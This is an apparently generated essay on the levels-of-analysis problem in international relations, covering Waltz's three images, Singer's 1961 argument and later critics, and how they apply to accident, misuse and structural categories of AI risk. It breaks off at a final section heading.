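# The Levels-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations and AI Risk Taxonomies

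## What a level of analysis is, and why AI risk lists raise the question

In international relations, a level of analysis is the scale of an explanation, which may be a single person, an agency inside a government, a state, a pair of states, or the whole international system. The level-of-analysis problem concerns how explanations at different scales fit together. Its name comes from *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, a 1961 article by the American political scientist J. David Singer. Common lists of AI risks raise a similar question because they put the malfunction of one machine next to rivalry between great powers, and it isn't obvious that entries so different in scale belong on one list.

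Historians can explain the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 in different ways. One might start with Kaiser Wilhelm II, the impulsive German emperor, who promised Austria-Hungary his backing against Serbia early in July. A steadier emperor might have held the Austrians back. Another historian might start with Germany's form of government. The chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament, and the generals made their war plans with little civilian supervision, so few people outside a small circle could have stopped them. A third might look beyond Germany to the absence of a world government that could protect one state from another. Without that protection, German leaders who watched Russia rearm had some reason to fight in 1914 instead of waiting to face a stronger Russia a few years later. On this account, German leaders would have faced much the same pressure under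 a different emperor or constitution.

All three answers could be true at once, but they call for different evidence. A researcher who blames the Kaiser's character would compare leaders who faced similar crises, and one who blames the constitution would compare types of government. The absence of a higher authority is harder to test as a cause, because there is only one modern international system and it has never had a government.

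Two more terms help keep these answers apart. The unit of analysis is the entity whose behaviour or condition a study describes or explains. The location of the cause is the scale at which an explanatory factor operates, whatever the study is trying to explain. If a historian asks why Germany went to war, her unit of analysis is a state, but she may locate the cause in one man's temperament or in the European balance of power.

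Textbooks differ slightly on how many levels there are. The E-International Relations student guide *Levels of Analysis in International Relations* lists four. The systemic level is the international system as a whole, including its distribution of power and patterns of interaction. The guide also includes the world economy, international law and the spread of technology at this level. The state level is the single state, with its government, society and goals. The group level covers parties, interest groups and bureaucracies, though specialists often give bureaucracies their own level, which covers the agencies and organisations inside a state, with their routines and bargaining. The individual level covers particular people, with their beliefs, fears and personalities. Statistical studies of war often use another unit, the dyad, which is a pair of states treated as one case.

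The guide separates the levels because there is too much material to handle at once. LibreTexts' *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline*, part of an open textbook, gives what seems a better reason. A writer who never fixes a level can cherry-pick evidence from whichever level suits the argument.

### Waltz's three images

The three answers about 1914 follow a scheme from *Man, the State, and War* (1959) by Kenneth Waltz, also an American political scientist. Singer was responding to this book. Waltz sorted theories of the causes of war into three "images". The first places the main cause in human nature and behaviour, the second in the internal structure of states, and the third in international anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states rather than chaos. In Halliday and Rosenberg's *Interview with Ken Waltz* (1998), Waltz recalled that while reading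 for an oral examination, he could not make sense of authors who seemed to talk past each other, until he wrote down that some thought the major causes lay with individuals, some with states and some with the system. He first called these "levels of analysis", but his wife persuaded him to write "image". He came to think it the more accurate word, because people who think in levels easily start to treat the choice of level as a matter of convenience or taste. Singer called the book an important pioneering attempt, but noted that Waltz had considered the choice of level only as it bears on the causes of war.

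Waltz gave the most weight to the third image. An appreciation from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says he dismissed the other two as unhelpful to theorists, which is too strong for the 1959 book. Ray (2001), in *Integrating Levels of Analysis in World Politics*, points out that Waltz had no difficulty combining all three images in a single explanation. Waltz himself described the third image as "the framework of state action", which leaves room for the causes in the other two images to operate within it. In 1914, anarchy explains why nothing prevented a war, while the Kaiser's promise and the generals' freedom from supervision help explain why this particular war started when it did.

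Singer was more cautious about combining levels. He held that researchers cannot combine statements about the international system with statements about single states without first translating one into the terms of the other.

### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy sorts items into classes by a stated criterion. Waltz's images form a taxonomy of theories. Risk managers use taxonomies of dangers, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed how they do this in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that match or exceed humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Practitioners in those industries consider some categorisation of risks essential, and Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies adopt one too. They note that, strictly, a typology rests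 on abstract concepts and a taxonomy on empirical data, but in practice people blend the two and call the result a taxonomy.

The most immediate use is finding gaps. An organisation lists the risks it knows about, arranges them in a useful order, and looks for missing entries. Koessler and Schuett give the example of aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which divides the causes of human mistakes into unsafe actions by individuals and latent conditions within the system. It divides unsafe actions into errors and violations, and errors into those of decision, skill and perception. An investigator who has described a pilot's poor decision but recorded nothing under latent conditions knows to look there next. The scheme's first division is itself one of scale, between a person and the organisation around them.

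Other uses of a taxonomy require more of the classes. A regulator may want to know what share of last year's incidents fell into each class. A court or an inquiry may use an incident's class to help decide who is responsible for it. Anyone with a limited budget will want to use the classes to choose remedies. For example, an airline should pay for training if most of its mishaps come from lapses of skill, but training won't help much if the main cause is exhausting rosters.

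For these purposes, people usually want a taxonomy to meet two formal requirements, which Koessler and Schuett also state. Its classes should be mutually exclusive, so that no item belongs to more than one, and collectively exhaustive, so that every relevant item belongs somewhere. The usual way to meet both requirements is to sort by one criterion at a time.

For an example of what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a bookshop has three shelves, labelled "novels", "paperbacks" and "books in French". A French paperback novel belongs on all three, and an English hardback cookbook belongs on none. Both faults arise because the labels mix genre, binding and language. The owner could sort by only one of these criteria, or use all three and give each combination its own shelf. With two values for each criterion (novel or not, paperback or not, French or not), that makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 shelves, and every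 book goes on exactly one.

An easier fix would be for the owner to keep her three labels, add a shelf called "other", and tell her staff to put each book on the first shelf it fits. The classes would then be exclusive and exhaustive. But counting the books on the paperback shelf would no longer give the number of paperbacks in the shop, because the paperback novels would all be on the shelf before it. So a scheme can pass both formal tests and still produce misleading counts.

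It can also be hard to assign a theory to only one of Waltz's images. He grouped Hans Morgenthau, probably the best-known international relations theorist of the time, with writers who trace war to human nature. Singer (1960) doubted this in *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis*, a review of Waltz's book. Morgenthau did write of forces inherent in human nature, but his whole theory is about how states behave within a system of states, so Singer would have moved him to the third image. Both placements are reasonable because a theory can take its starting assumption from one scale and explain events at another. Waltz's scheme needs a further rule to decide which scale determines the theory's image.

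Even a tidy classification can leave much unexplained. In his 1961 article, Singer repeated political scientist Herbert McClosky's complaint about another scheme, a long list of the factors that shape foreign policy decisions. McClosky thought that until its makers specified how the factors relate to each other, the list would remain a set of categories and "like any taxonomy, fairly limited in its utility".

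### Accident, misuse and structure on one list

This report discusses the three categories of AI risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which added structural risk to the existing categories of accident and misuse risk. Accident risk is possible harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something. Misuse risk is possible harm from people using an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when fraudsters automate phishing messages. Structural risk is possible harm that arises because AI shapes, or is shaped by, the incentives and environment of competing actors.

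Structural risk is the least intuitive of the three, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each side being confident that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. AI could undermine that confidence by making it much easier to process surveillance data and track missile submarines. A state that can no longer count on its submarines surviving has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its leaders want only to defend themselves. A war could follow in which no AI system malfunctioned, nobody misused one, and perhaps none took part in the fighting.

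Zwetsloot and Dafoe take their historical parallel from the same war of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped cause and widen the war even though the trains ran as their designers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still argue about how much the railways mattered, but their point depends only on whether such a thing could happen.

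The categories matter because people attach different remedies to them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that policies against misuse tend to target a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while policies against accidents tend to promote more careful engineering and systems that people can interpret and that don't fail catastrophically in new conditions. They think neither approach does much about a structural risk, since changing one actor's behaviour would often barely reduce the danger. Shared norms and institutions, which change the behaviour of many actors together, have a better chance.

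These items seem to differ in size. A faulty system is one piece of technology, a malicious user is one person or group, and a competitive race is a relation among several companies or states. The list loosely resembles Waltz's images, with the malicious user roughly matching the first image and the race roughly matching the third. But an AI system isn't a statesman, and nothing on the AI list corresponds neatly to a state's form of government.

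The criterion is also unclear. Koessler and Schuett summarise the distinction by saying that humans intend harm in misuse but not in accidents, while structural risks involve complex interactions of economic, political and societal forces. On that reading, misuse and accidents already cover every case, since harm is either intended or not, so structural risk either overlaps with them or is defined by a different criterion.

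These categories can overlap. Suppose a company hears that a rival is about to launch a product, cuts its safety testing short, and releases a model that sometimes fails to refuse dangerous requests. A criminal discovers this and uses the model to break into a hospital's records. An engineer would probably call the incident an accident, a prosecutor would call it misuse, and an economist who studies competition would call it structural, all without making a factual error.

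Suppose a regulator reviews 100 incidents and finds a system fault in 50, a malicious user in 30 and competitive pressure in 60. The labels add up to 140 because some incidents have more than one. Readers will misunderstand the figures if they treat them as shares of a single whole, but can still use them to see how often competitive pressure was present. The same thing could happen in the bookshop, where nothing differs in scale. The problem here is that the classes overlap, which doesn't yet show that mixing levels causes any problem of its own.

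An AI risk list that mixes a machine, a person and a competitive race may be untidy but harmless, and still remind people where to look. Or it may have the fault that Singer found in the study of international relations, where people combined claims about a whole system with claims about its members without working out what either implied about the other. In that case, the list could lead people to wrong conclusions about where the danger comes from and what would reduce it.

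## Singer's 1961 argument, step by step

Singer spends most of his sixteen-page article comparing what a researcher gains and loses by working at each of two levels, the international system and the single state. He waits until the last two pages to claim that researchers can't simply add statements about the system to statements about states. The earlier comparison helps explain why he thought two accurate accounts of the same events might not fit together.

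Singer had begun working on the problem at least a year earlier. In *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis*, his April 1960 review of Waltz's book, he accepted three levels as enough, arguing that pressure groups, social classes and parties affect world politics mainly through the state. He was less convinced that the system was the most important cause of war. People can change the system, and leaders respond to it as they perceive it, so he suggested that leaders' perceptions might matter more than the system itself. His footnotes mention a paradox that other social scientists constantly face. They also cite a debate among sociologists about how to study social organisation and an article on governments and peoples as subjects for peace research. He seems already to have seen the choice of level as a problem for social science generally.

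By 1961 Singer had cut the three levels to two. He no longer gave individual leaders a level of their own, and he discussed their perceptions only as a difficulty in studying states.

### Vertical drift

In any field an observer can study the parts or the whole. Singer's examples include flowers and gardens, cars and traffic jams, and delinquents and gangs. He thought other social scientists had debated the choice exhaustively, while students of international relations had scarcely raised it. They moved between the whole system, regions, coalitions, nations, social classes and individuals "as the needs of the moment required". Most settled on the nation but kept what he called a "propensity for vertical drift". He partly blamed the field's slow theoretical progress on their lack of concern about this drift.

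Singer doesn't name an author who drifts between levels or show the damage in a particular book, but a hypothetical case illustrates the problem. Suppose a historian of the early Cold War explains American policy by the country's position as one of two great powers, and Soviet policy by Stalin's personality and communist doctrine. Even if each chapter were accurate, a reader would come away thinking that the United States responded to its circumstances while the Soviet Union acted from character. Much of that contrast would come from the historian's change of level. It might shrink or disappear if she explained both governments by their position, or both by their leaders.

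### Describing, explaining and predicting

Singer compared the levels using three requirements for any analytical model, meaning a simplified picture of how some part of the world works. A model should describe its subject accurately, explain the relationships within it, and offer some promise of reliable prediction.

These demands can conflict, and Singer put explanation first because he considered it the main purpose of theory. Where it conflicts with description, he thought a researcher should accept a less accurate picture. He also thought an explanation should be parsimonious, meaning it should use few factors. He cited a critic's complaint that a researcher who tried to handle all the variables in one elaborate model of foreign policy decisions could finish only a few comparative studies in a lifetime.

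Singer puts prediction last because he thought it the easiest. Someone who doesn't know how an engine works can still predict that a slow car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator. Similarly, he says, we can predict that a nation under military attack will respond in kind, but the processes that lead to the response are much harder to describe and understand.

He used maps to show why some inaccuracy is tolerable. Nobody can flatten the globe without distorting it. The Mercator projection, the familiar rectangular world map, stretches distances more and more towards the poles, while a gnomonic projection centred on a pole gets worse towards the equator. Each is still useful for certain purposes, so a mapmaker has to decide where distortion will do least harm. (Singer is slightly unfair to Mercator, whose map keeps compass bearings true. That is why sailors valued it, and it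 rather helps his point.)

The map comparison also shows how two good pictures can be impossible to simply add together, although Singer didn't use it that way. Suppose a navigator measures the first leg of a voyage as 4 centimetres on a Mercator map and the second as 6 centimetres on a polar gnomonic map. Both measurements are correct, but their sum of 10 centimetres doesn't give the distance of the voyage. She has to convert each into kilometres first, using a scale that changes across each map. The conversion formulas are exact and easy to look up. International relations had nothing comparable in 1961, so the analogy makes the problem look easier than it was.

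### Working at the level of the system

Researchers at the systemic level study the overall pattern of dealings among states. Singer thought that only this level lets them see international relations as a whole, including how coalitions form and dissolve, how often a particular distribution of power occurs and how long it lasts, and how the system responds to changes in formal political institutions. The work is also manageable because they don't have to find out what goes on inside each government.

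A scholar who studies the international system as a whole mainly gives up explanatory power. People tend to credit whatever they are studying with more influence than it has, so she will probably exaggerate the system's effect on states and overlook their effect on it. Her account will become more deterministic, with governments doing what their circumstances require. Singer adds that none of this is inevitable, since one could treat the system as a passive setting in which states act.

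She also has to assume that states are much alike. Singer's example is Morgenthau's assumption that statesmen think and act in terms of interest defined as power. If "power" is defined narrowly, the assumption is a caricature, like the economist's model of a person who cares only about gain. If it is defined broadly, it covers almost any goal a government might have, and she must then break it down again to learn why two governments behave differently. Either way, she is treating states like billiard balls, whose insides make no difference to how they move.

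Singer argues that research at the systemic level can, on its own, establish correlations but not causes. Suppose that military spending rises in most countries within two years of the emergence of a new great power. A researcher at that level can report the pattern and may even use it to forecast the next rise, but she can't tell whether governments were reacting to the new power or just spending the proceeds of a worldwide boom. To find out, someone has to study how governments set their budgets.

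### Working at the level of the state

Western scholars traditionally focused on the single state, and the main advantage of doing so is detail. A researcher who studies a few governments closely can see how they differ and compare them meaningfully. She can also study how officials reach their decisions, which Singer thought was possible only at this level.

Singer thought that analysts who study individual nations tend to exaggerate the differences between them. This makes national bias more likely, he argued, because they tend to see virtues in their own nation and vices in its current adversaries. He called this "Ptolemaic parochialism", after the astronomer who put the earth at the centre of the universe. As evidence, he cited the major American international relations textbooks published since 1945, which paid so much attention to the Soviet Union and the American national interest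 that he thought most of them could equally well pass as studies of American foreign policy.

At the national level, a researcher also has to ask where a state's goals come from and how its institutions select them, whereas at the systemic level she could ignore goals or give every state the same ones. Singer didn't think she could assume that nations pursue goals of their own choosing, since circumstances may push them towards outcomes they neither foresaw nor wanted. He took the middle position that nations have little control over where they are heading but do prefer some outcomes and plan for them.

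The remaining difficulty, which revives Singer's 1960 argument, is whether to explain a government's behaviour by its actual conditions or by what its leaders believed about them. Singer points out that a person who steps out of a tenth-storey window will fall whatever he believes about gravity, but his beliefs strongly influence whether he steps out. Likewise, a neighbour's army could defeat a country whose leaders had never noticed it, but it could hardly have prompted them to seek an alliance beforehand.

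Singer breaks this dispute into four parts. Researchers disagree about whether social forces affect people who are unaware of them, and about whether an explanation must include every step between cause and effect. They also disagree about whether anyone can reliably observe what policymakers perceived. Finally, some think of a nation as a single entity, which can't literally perceive anything, while others think of it as a group of people, who can. Singer sets out the arguments and mostly leaves the reader to choose.

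### The verdict, and a gap in it

Singer ends by comparing the two levels. He finds that the system level gives a more complete description and the state level a more detailed one. He considers them about equally promising for prediction. For explanation, he clearly prefers the state level, because it allows researchers to replace "mere correlation" with causation.

Singer's preference for the state level depends on whether an explanation has to trace the steps by which outside pressure becomes policy, a question he had left open a few pages earlier. If it does, a researcher who can look inside governments has an obvious advantage. But Singer had also set out the opposite view, that a sound deduction from a coherent theory may explain behaviour as well as error-prone evidence about who perceived what. That view gives no reason to rank the state level higher. Singer partly acknowledges this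 when he calls the state level's explanations more satisfactory "from the empiricist's point of view".

Singer did not recommend the state level, even though he thought it explained better and had said that explanation matters most. His reason was that researchers want to know different things. A policymaker will usually ask how a particular country would react to a planned move, while a scholar may ask about a whole class of countries or about the system. This seems to me a good reason for having both kinds of study, but it also means that his three demands don't settle the choice, which depends mostly on the research question.

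### The two pairs of statements

Singer then considers whether the difference between the two levels is only verbal, since both deal with the same wars, alliances and governments. He answers with two pairs of statements, which are illustrations rather than findings. The table paraphrases them.

| Subject | Statement about the system | Statement about states |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | When two of the most powerful states are in political conflict, the system tends strongly to bipolarise, or split into two camps. | When a powerful state is in political conflict with a rival of about equal strength, it tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its coalition. |
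| Stability | The system is more stable when power is widely diffused than when states have grouped into well-defined coalitions. | When a state's decision-makers find it hard to sort other states into friends and foes, they tend to treat all of them more uniformly and moderately. |

Singer allows that each statement about rivalry could be true and useful on its own, but researchers would test them in different ways. To test the statement about the system, they would need a set of periods, some with a conflict between leading powers and some without, and a measure of how far states had divided into camps in each. To test the statement about states, they would look for powerful states in conflict with a peer and record how they treated their neighbours. Fifty well-documented cases of states putting pressure on their neighbours might all come from the same decade of one rivalry, which would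 count as a single case at the systemic level.

Here Singer says that researchers "could not add these two kinds of statements together" and so build up a growing body of general findings. He doesn't define "add", but the two statements about the system show what successful addition looks like. If rivalry between leading powers tends to split the system into camps, and a system with well-defined camps is less stable than one with diffuse power, then such a rivalry probably makes the system less stable. The conclusion is only probable because tendencies don't always chain together as neatly as strict rules. Neither statement gives that conclusion by itself. It follows because the formation of camps is the outcome in one statement and a condition in the other.

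Singer next tries a diagonal combination, taking the statement about the system from one row and the statement about states from the other. For example, the first might be that rivalry between leading powers splits the system into camps, and the second that decision-makers who can't tell friends from foes behave moderately. Little follows from the two together, and Singer says that such statements would "defy theoretical integration". He adds that one "may well be a corollary of the other", but that they are not immediately combinable and "a prior translation from one level to another must take place".

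This example lacks a statement linking camps to perceptions. A researcher might propose that leaders find it easier to tell friends from foes once most states have joined a camp. She could then argue that rivalry between leading powers makes governments less moderate towards some of their neighbours. But the link is an empirical claim and could be wrong, since leaders might distrust their own allies or be unable to read the states that stayed outside both camps. If she leaves it unstated, readers may not think to check it.

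Singer's concession about corollaries points to a second problem with adding statements from different levels. If one statement follows from the other, a researcher who counts them as two findings overstates what she knows, because she has one finding in two forms. Statements from different levels can therefore fail to add up because they are too loosely or too closely connected, and a translation would show which.

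Singer wrote that if scholars spent the next ten years gathering data and doing no speculative work, theory would probably be no further advanced unless they shared a common frame of reference. Without one, they would have only a growing collection of separate facts and very limited generalisations.

### What Singer did not claim

Later writers have attributed several positions to Singer that are simpler than his own. Onuf (1995), in *Levels*, wrote that the problem as formulated is which level to choose, and Singer did want researchers to choose one. But he said the problem was not to decide which level is most valuable to the discipline and then stick to it "from now unto eternity". He expected scholars to change levels as their research needs changed, and thought they should, but he ruled out changing "in the midst of a study". He also regarded the system and the state as only two of the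 more common options, and thought that others might prove more fruitful. He expected the state to decline, and perhaps eventually disappear, as a significant actor if it could no longer perform its functions.

The political scientist John Gerard Ruggie gave an even thinner reading in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983). He complained of "inordinate confusion" about the subject and wrote that the problem as originally defined "simply says" that the international system and national states are two different levels. That reading covers Singer's starting point but leaves out non-addition and translation, which make the difference between levels a problem.

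Other readers have overstated Singer's claim. Ray quotes him as concluding that statements at different levels "would defy theoretical integration", but omits the words that follow, about corollaries and prior translation. Without them, Singer seems to say that integration is impossible. In footnote 22, however, he explicitly says that one could conceivably develop a model that embraces both levels without losing clarity or consistency. He thought nobody had yet done so, though the political scientist Morton Kaplan had come fairly close in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957).

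Ray also reports that a well-known textbook credits Singer with introducing the idea of levels of analysis, although Waltz's book came first. Singer's own contribution was the argument about how statements at different levels relate to each other.

### Testing the argument

Singer offers two examples and no proof. Whether that is enough depends on what he meant by saying that the statements can't be added.

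Singer probably meant that a researcher can't draw new conclusions from statements at different levels without a further premise. He can't have meant that nobody may assert both, since two true statements are true together whatever their levels. For the two statements about rivalry, a proof would need to show that either could be true while the other was false.

Singer's statement about states and his statement about the system do not imply each other, as two hypothetical worlds show. Each has two rival great powers and eight smaller states. In the first, the great powers always press all eight to join them, and the eight always refuse. The statement about states is true, but the system never splits into camps. In the second, the great powers press nobody, but frightened small states regularly seek protection, four from each great power. The system splits into two camps, but the statement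 about states is false. Inferring one statement from the other therefore requires a premise about how small states respond. Singer could have made this argument in a paragraph, and it would have supported the modest version of his claim.

A general proof would be harder, because it would have to cover every pair of statements from different levels. A theorem in formal logic that William Craig published in 1957 comes close. It implies that if two consistent sets of statements share no descriptive terms, combining them yields no new conclusions in the vocabulary of either one (leaving aside conclusions about how many things exist). For example, adding a theory that mentions only beliefs and moderation to one that mentions only camps and stability yields no new conclusions about camps and stability unless somebody supplies a statement containing terms from both. This fits Singer's diagonal example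 quite well.

But statements at different levels often share terms. Both of his statements about rivalry mention powerful states in political conflict, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Some systemic facts are totals of facts about states. Moul (1973), in *The Level of Analysis Problem Revisited*, gives the example of deaths from interstate war, which researchers translate from the state level to the system level by adding up each state's deaths. So non-addition can't be a general rule about levels. Whether it holds depends on what the statements say and how researchers have defined their terms.

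Adding up totals doesn't remove the difficulty when the question is about a relationship between two variables. Moul connects Singer's problem with a 1950 article by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, who showed that a correlation between two characteristics across groups can differ from the correlation across the individuals in them. A researcher may total alliances and war deaths correctly but still be unable to infer from the correlation between the totals how alliances affect a single state.

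A much stronger claim would be that no translation between the levels could ever succeed. Proving it would require ruling out every possible linking premise, including those nobody has thought of yet. Singer gave no such argument, and footnote 22 indicates that he didn't believe the conclusion. Later specialists have generally treated translation as difficult rather than hopeless. Achen and Shively (1995), in *Cross-Level Inference*, argue that inference between levels depends unusually heavily on knowledge of the subject, so no single statistical method will suit every case. Sprinz, in *Cross-Level Inference in Political Science*, reviews several methods for overcoming the distortions that aggregation can cause.

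Singer's remark about slow progress is a separate claim about how research goes in practice. To support it, he would need to show that research that kept to one level produced more reliable generalisations than research that drifted between levels, which he didn't attempt. His suspicion was reasonable, but the field was young and short of data in 1961, and either fact might explain the slow progress equally well.

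### Is the rule too strict?

Singer's rule against shifting levels within a study doesn't quite follow from his claims about translation, even if those claims are all correct. If the problem with a shift is the missing translation, an author who supplies the translation has done nothing wrong. The argument supports only the weaker rule that an author who shifts levels must say how they connect.

LibreTexts recommends something closer to the weaker rule. In its example, a researcher studying Germany's 2015 decision to admit hundreds of thousands of refugees could examine refugee flows and the attitudes of partner countries, and also Chancellor Angela Merkel's beliefs and understanding of the problem, provided the researcher collects suitable evidence for each. Leaving either out seems to gain little. Singer might not have objected, since the researcher is explaining the same decision throughout.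 Critics later argued that his article conflates what a study explains with where the causes lie.

The best defence of the strict rule is practical. By Singer's account, nobody had a satisfactory two-level model in 1961, so an author who changed level halfway through was almost certainly doing so without translating between the levels. A simple prohibition is easier to follow and enforce than a requirement to state linking premises, which few people knew how to write. Singer's later work with the historian Melvin Small was consistent with the rule, as they published separate studies of alliances and war from 1815 to 1945, one about individual states and one about the system.

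When levels are studied separately, someone still has to connect the results, and too much caution about mixing levels can hinder that work. In the 1960s, the political scientist Wolfram Hanrieder looked for concepts that would apply both inside states and between them, but insisted that they first pass a "crucial test of isomorphism", meaning roughly that they have the same form in both places. Moul asked how the concepts could pass if nobody would allow them to be tested. Testing the premise about small states in Singer's example also requires connecting levels. To find out whether pressure from a great power splits the system, a researcher has to trace the pressure from the governments that apply it to the neighbours that give in or refuse, and then count the resulting camps.

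## Two meanings of "level", and which one the argument needs

Whether Singer's warning applies to a particular study depends on which of the field's two meanings of "level" is used. Ray traces the split to Waltz and Singer. For Waltz, who sorted the causes of war, a level is where a cause is located. Singer was mainly concerned with the entity that a study describes or explains.

Suppose a historian explains Germany's decision to fight in 1914 by the European balance of power. Her explanation is at the systemic level in Waltz's sense, because the cause is a feature of the international system, but at the state level in Singer's sense, because it explains what one state did. Two readers could therefore disagree about the level of her explanation while agreeing about everything in her book.

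Many writers use "level" for both meanings. Ray quotes a textbook by Bruce Russett and colleagues that defines levels as "points on an ordered scale of size and complexity" and applies the term both to actors and to influences on them. He accepts that this reflects how people talk, but he thinks it hides a difference that matters when researchers try to combine their results. He also points out that some units of analysis don't act. The international system has no goals and makes no decisions, but researchers can still explain its condition, such as the number of wars in a given decade.

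### What Singer's claim requires

Singer claimed that statements at different levels defy theoretical integration. In 1998 Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, said this makes sense only if levels refer to the dependent variable, the thing a study sets out to explain. Ray quotes the remark in support of his own reading, and it seems right. If levels were locations of causes, Singer would have been saying that nobody can combine a statement about the Kaiser's temperament with one about the balance of power, which historians do all the time and Waltz did too.

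The claim is more plausible when it is about entities. Singer's two statements about rivalry are hard to combine because one explains whether the system splits into camps and the other explains how a powerful state treats its neighbours. The location of the cause can't be the reason, since both statements start from the same cause, a conflict between leading powers.

Singer didn't always use this meaning. When he warned that a scholar of the whole system would exaggerate its effect on states, he was treating the system as a source of causes and states as the things affected. Ray allows for this by saying that Singer refers "primarily" to the entity.

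The ambiguity matters for Singer's rule against changing levels within a study. A researcher who starts by explaining Germany's decision and ends by explaining how often wars occur has changed her subject, and readers should want to know how she got from one to the other. If she explains Germany's decision by both one man's temperament and the balance of power, she has only named two causes of the same decision, and Singer's argument about translation is no objection to that.

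### Several causes of one outcome

Ray says that if levels are only locations of causes, researchers can integrate them by putting factors from different scales into one model. His example is a 1999 study by John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who wanted to predict whether a pair of states would become involved in a militarised dispute. They included the degree of democracy in the pair, a dyadic factor, and the average degree of democracy in the international system.

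A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the percentage risk that a pair of states has a dispute in a given year is

risk = 6 − 3J − 2S

where J is 1 if both states are democracies and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of all states that are democracies. When half of all states are democracies, S is 0.5. Two democracies then have a risk of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2%, and any other pair has a risk of 6 − 0 − 1 = 5%. J and S describe things of very different sizes, but a researcher can add their effects because both are in percentage points of risk for one pair.

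The effect of S is harder to estimate than the effect of J. A system of 100 states has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so a study of 50 years has 247,500 yearly observations of J. But S has the same value for every pair in a given year, so the study has only 50 yearly observations of S. If trade grew or nuclear weapons spread over the same half-century, the researcher may struggle to separate their effects from the effect of S.

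Ray says that quantitative researchers, at least, agree on how to weigh factors from different scales, which is to compare how strongly each factor is statistically related to the outcome. This method only works for causes that vary, so it can't measure the effect of anarchy, which was present for every pair of states in every year.

Ray adds that combining factors in a theoretically coherent way is not so easy. A researcher can put J and S in one equation without knowing why the average for the whole world should matter to two particular states. Ray, like other scholars of democracy and war, suggests assuming that leaders care most about staying in power. Such a leader worries about domestic opponents because they might remove him, and about a foreign enemy because a defeat could also drive him from office. Causes inside and outside the state then work through the same decision.

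If democratic leaders and dictators face different threats to their positions, their states will probably behave differently too. Ray acknowledges a drawback to accepting this, which is that a theorist can no longer treat all states as alike, and so has a much harder time working out what happens when many of them interact.

### Explanations of different things

Suppose another researcher predicts the number of wars in the whole system each year from the share of democracies. Her equation also contains S, but she can't add its effect to the effects in the first equation, because its effect is measured in wars per year and theirs are measured in percentage points of risk for one pair. As Ray points out about such comparisons, even "democracy" is a different variable in the two studies. Her variable is the share of democracies in the system, while the first study uses how democratic each of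 the pair's two governments is.

To connect the equations, a researcher would need to know how many pairs of each kind existed, how many disputes became wars, and how many separate disputes belonged to the same war. Comparing the strength of the statistical relationships won't help. Ray thinks no method that simple could settle how analyses of different entities relate, even in principle.

Whether two explanations compete also depends on what they explain. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that a theory of bureaucratic politics is not an alternative to treating the state as a single actor, just as a theory of the firm is not an alternative to a theory of the market. An economist can use both theories, explaining what a firm does by bargaining between managers and explaining prices by supply and demand.

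Waltz's comparison works for his own theory, in which he treated the state as a single actor to simplify his explanation of how states interact. It doesn't work against someone who claims that a particular government went to war after rationally calculating its interests, because a story about rival ministries is then a competing account of the same decision. Ray similarly distinguishes assumptions about states, which theorists use as a basis for studying interactions, from hypotheses about states, which they use to try to understand the states themselves.

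### Other ways of dividing the problem

Several other writers have tried to clear up the confusion. Moul already distinguished levels from units in 1973, and the misleading correlations he took from Robinson are a problem about units rather than about where causes are located.

Yurdusev (2007), in *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"*, uses "unit" for what is studied (the actor and the object) and "level" for how it is studied (the method and context). Yurdusev doesn't think the two can be completely separated, because the idea of a whole links them. A ministry, for example, is a whole to someone who studies its officials and a part to someone who studies the government. The distinction between unit and level is useful for planning research, but less useful for deciding whether two causes belong in one model, since a method or context isn't necessarily a cause.

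In 1995 Barry Buzan separated levels as units of analysis from levels as sources of explanation, which is close to Ray's distinction. The sources include structure, meaning how units are arranged, and process, meaning how they interact, and Buzan separated these from the scale of the units. A ministry has a structure just as the international system does, so calling a cause structural doesn't specify its scale.

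Another option is to define a level as a social structure that a researcher examines for its effects on another structure, or on itself. Whether a structure is a level then depends on what the researcher is studying. The German state is a level when someone studies its effect on the Kaiser's choices, and a unit of analysis when someone studies the effect of the balance of power on Germany. The main advantage of this definition is probably that researchers can't easily name a level without also naming what they are explaining.

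Onuf was more interested in how many schemes had appeared by 1995. A researcher now had to choose a scheme before she could choose a level. Onuf also asked whether a field organised into levels faithfully represents the world at all. The choice of scheme matters less if the researcher keeps causes and units separate. Adding regions or bureaucracies to Waltz's three images lets her place a cause more precisely, but she still has to say what it causes.

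Donnelly (2023) goes further in *From Levels of Analysis to Levels of Organization*, objecting that scholars who use levels of analysis treat causes at different levels as independent variables and distinct sources of explanation. He prefers levels of organisation, an idea familiar in biology, where cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. On this view, levels exist in the world as well as in a researcher's plans, and a whole can have properties its parts lack. In *Systems and Relations*, the opening chapter of the same book, his examples include diamond and graphite, which are both carbon with the atoms arranged differently.

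The equation for pairs of states shows one way Donnelly's objection could matter. S, the share of democracies in the system, includes the two states in the pair, so J and S overlap. The overlap is slight in a system of 100 states. In a system of five, however, the pair would make up 40% of the states counted in S, and it would be odd to call the pair and the system distinct sources of explanation.

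However, Donnelly asks readers to accept his view for the sake of argument, and he cites critics of levels of organisation within biology. His carbon example also supports less than he claims. He holds that an international system has properties that even the most intensive study of its parts and their interactions can't explain. Yet a physicist can explain why diamond is hard if she knows how carbon atoms bond and how they are arranged. She would fail only if she had a list of the atoms without their arrangement. The premise about small states missing from Singer's example is also about how the parts fit together.

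### Are agents and structures a question of levels?

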